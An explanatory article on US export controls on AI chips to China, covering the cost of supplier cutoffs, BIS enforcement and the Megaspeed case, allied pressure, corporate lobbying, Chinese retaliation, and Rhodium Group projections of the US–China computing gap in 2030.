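The power to coerce is greatest when one country controls nearly all of an input. In a standard model of demand, losing suppliers that provide a share ω of an input multiplies the cost of getting the same useful amount by

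(1 − ω)^(−1 ÷ (σ − 1)).

Here σ measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier for another. The table assumes σ = 3, which is only an illustration.

| Share the coercing country controls | Cost after a cutoff |
|---|---|
| 96% | 5.0 times as high |
| 90% | 3.2 times |
| 65% | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times |

American designers account for 96 percent of the world's computing power. A country that relied on them for the same share of its own could reduce its loss from a cutoff by more than a third by getting another 6 percent elsewhere. China, at the 65 percent that IFP expected for 2027, would already have removed most of the threat.

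The formula is too optimistic for China because it assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as buyers want at the same price, which Huawei can't do. The theory explains why China tries to diversify, but how fast it succeeds depends on memory yields and chipmaking machines.

### Can Washington keep it up?

Controls last only as long as they are enforced. BIS spends about $55 million a year on export enforcement, less than 1 percent of the $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips that Megaspeed alone has reportedly bought. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), reports in November alleged that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also delayed putting the company on the Entity List for months, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, and a larger enforcement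 budget would not have prevented that delay.

BIS can sometimes block a sale by not deciding on the application. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House disclosure that ChinaTalk describes. BIS returned every application without action. Approving them would have roughly doubled China's overseas capacity.

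Other governments have to cooperate too, because most of the chips and data centres are on their territory. Countries that tolerate evasion risk trade penalties and, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a worse status under American export rules. Threats worked on Malaysia, which wants to keep its data-centre industry. Threatening Japan or the Netherlands is riskier, because their companies make equipment that American chipmakers need.

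Companies lobby both for and against chip export controls. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how Jensen Huang spent years cultivating officials in Washington, Taipei and Beijing so that Nvidia could keep selling to China. Anthropic argues for tighter rules. Nvidia's side was weaker for less than two weeks in November, until Huang returned as chief executive.

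Beijing can make each new control more damaging to America by retaliating. It extended its truce on minerals in November, but Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that "we do have many options". Brian Wong of Hong Kong University listed regulatory reviews and pressure on American companies' access to the Chinese market. Such measures affect firms such as Boeing that have nothing to do with AI chips and may ask Washington to ease the controls.

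The largest threat to the controls may be Washington's own changes of mind. In January 2026 the administration opened the licensed path for the H200 while Congress was considering limits on renting. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the two together sent mixed signals about what the United States wanted to achieve. Suppose three routes are closed and each closure has a 20 percent chance of lapsing in a given year. If the lapses are independent, the chance that all three closures last two years is

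0.8⁶ ≈ 26 percent.

A short lapse in controls can also do lasting damage, because chips that enter China while a route is open for a few months stay there after it closes.

### How wide could the gap be in 2030?

Rhodium Group modelled two American policies. Under the first, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers. Under the second, Washington strictly enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use.

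| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on renting | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Enforcement accounts for most of the difference in the American lead in 2027, but by 2030 China's own factories matter just as much. The 2030 lead is fivefold whether Washington makes a deal and Chinese production disappoints, or Washington enforces every control and Chinese production does well. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory may therefore stay important for longer than controls on finished chips, because they help determine which of the last two columns applies.

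Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the smuggling routes and the unregulated part of the rental market. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy between the two is more likely, in which turnover among Trump's advisers and fear of retaliation prevent a full commitment to either. China would then keep spending on self-reliance, and the United States would not get the full benefit of its lead.

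Whether a delay of a few months is worth it depends partly on how AI develops. Some supporters of controls, including Anthropic, expect AI systems to start building their own successors soon. If the first country to reach that point gains a lasting lead, a four-month delay in 2027 could be decisive. Huang and others expect steadier progress. If they are right, the delay will make little difference by 2030, but Huawei's supply of memory will be very important.
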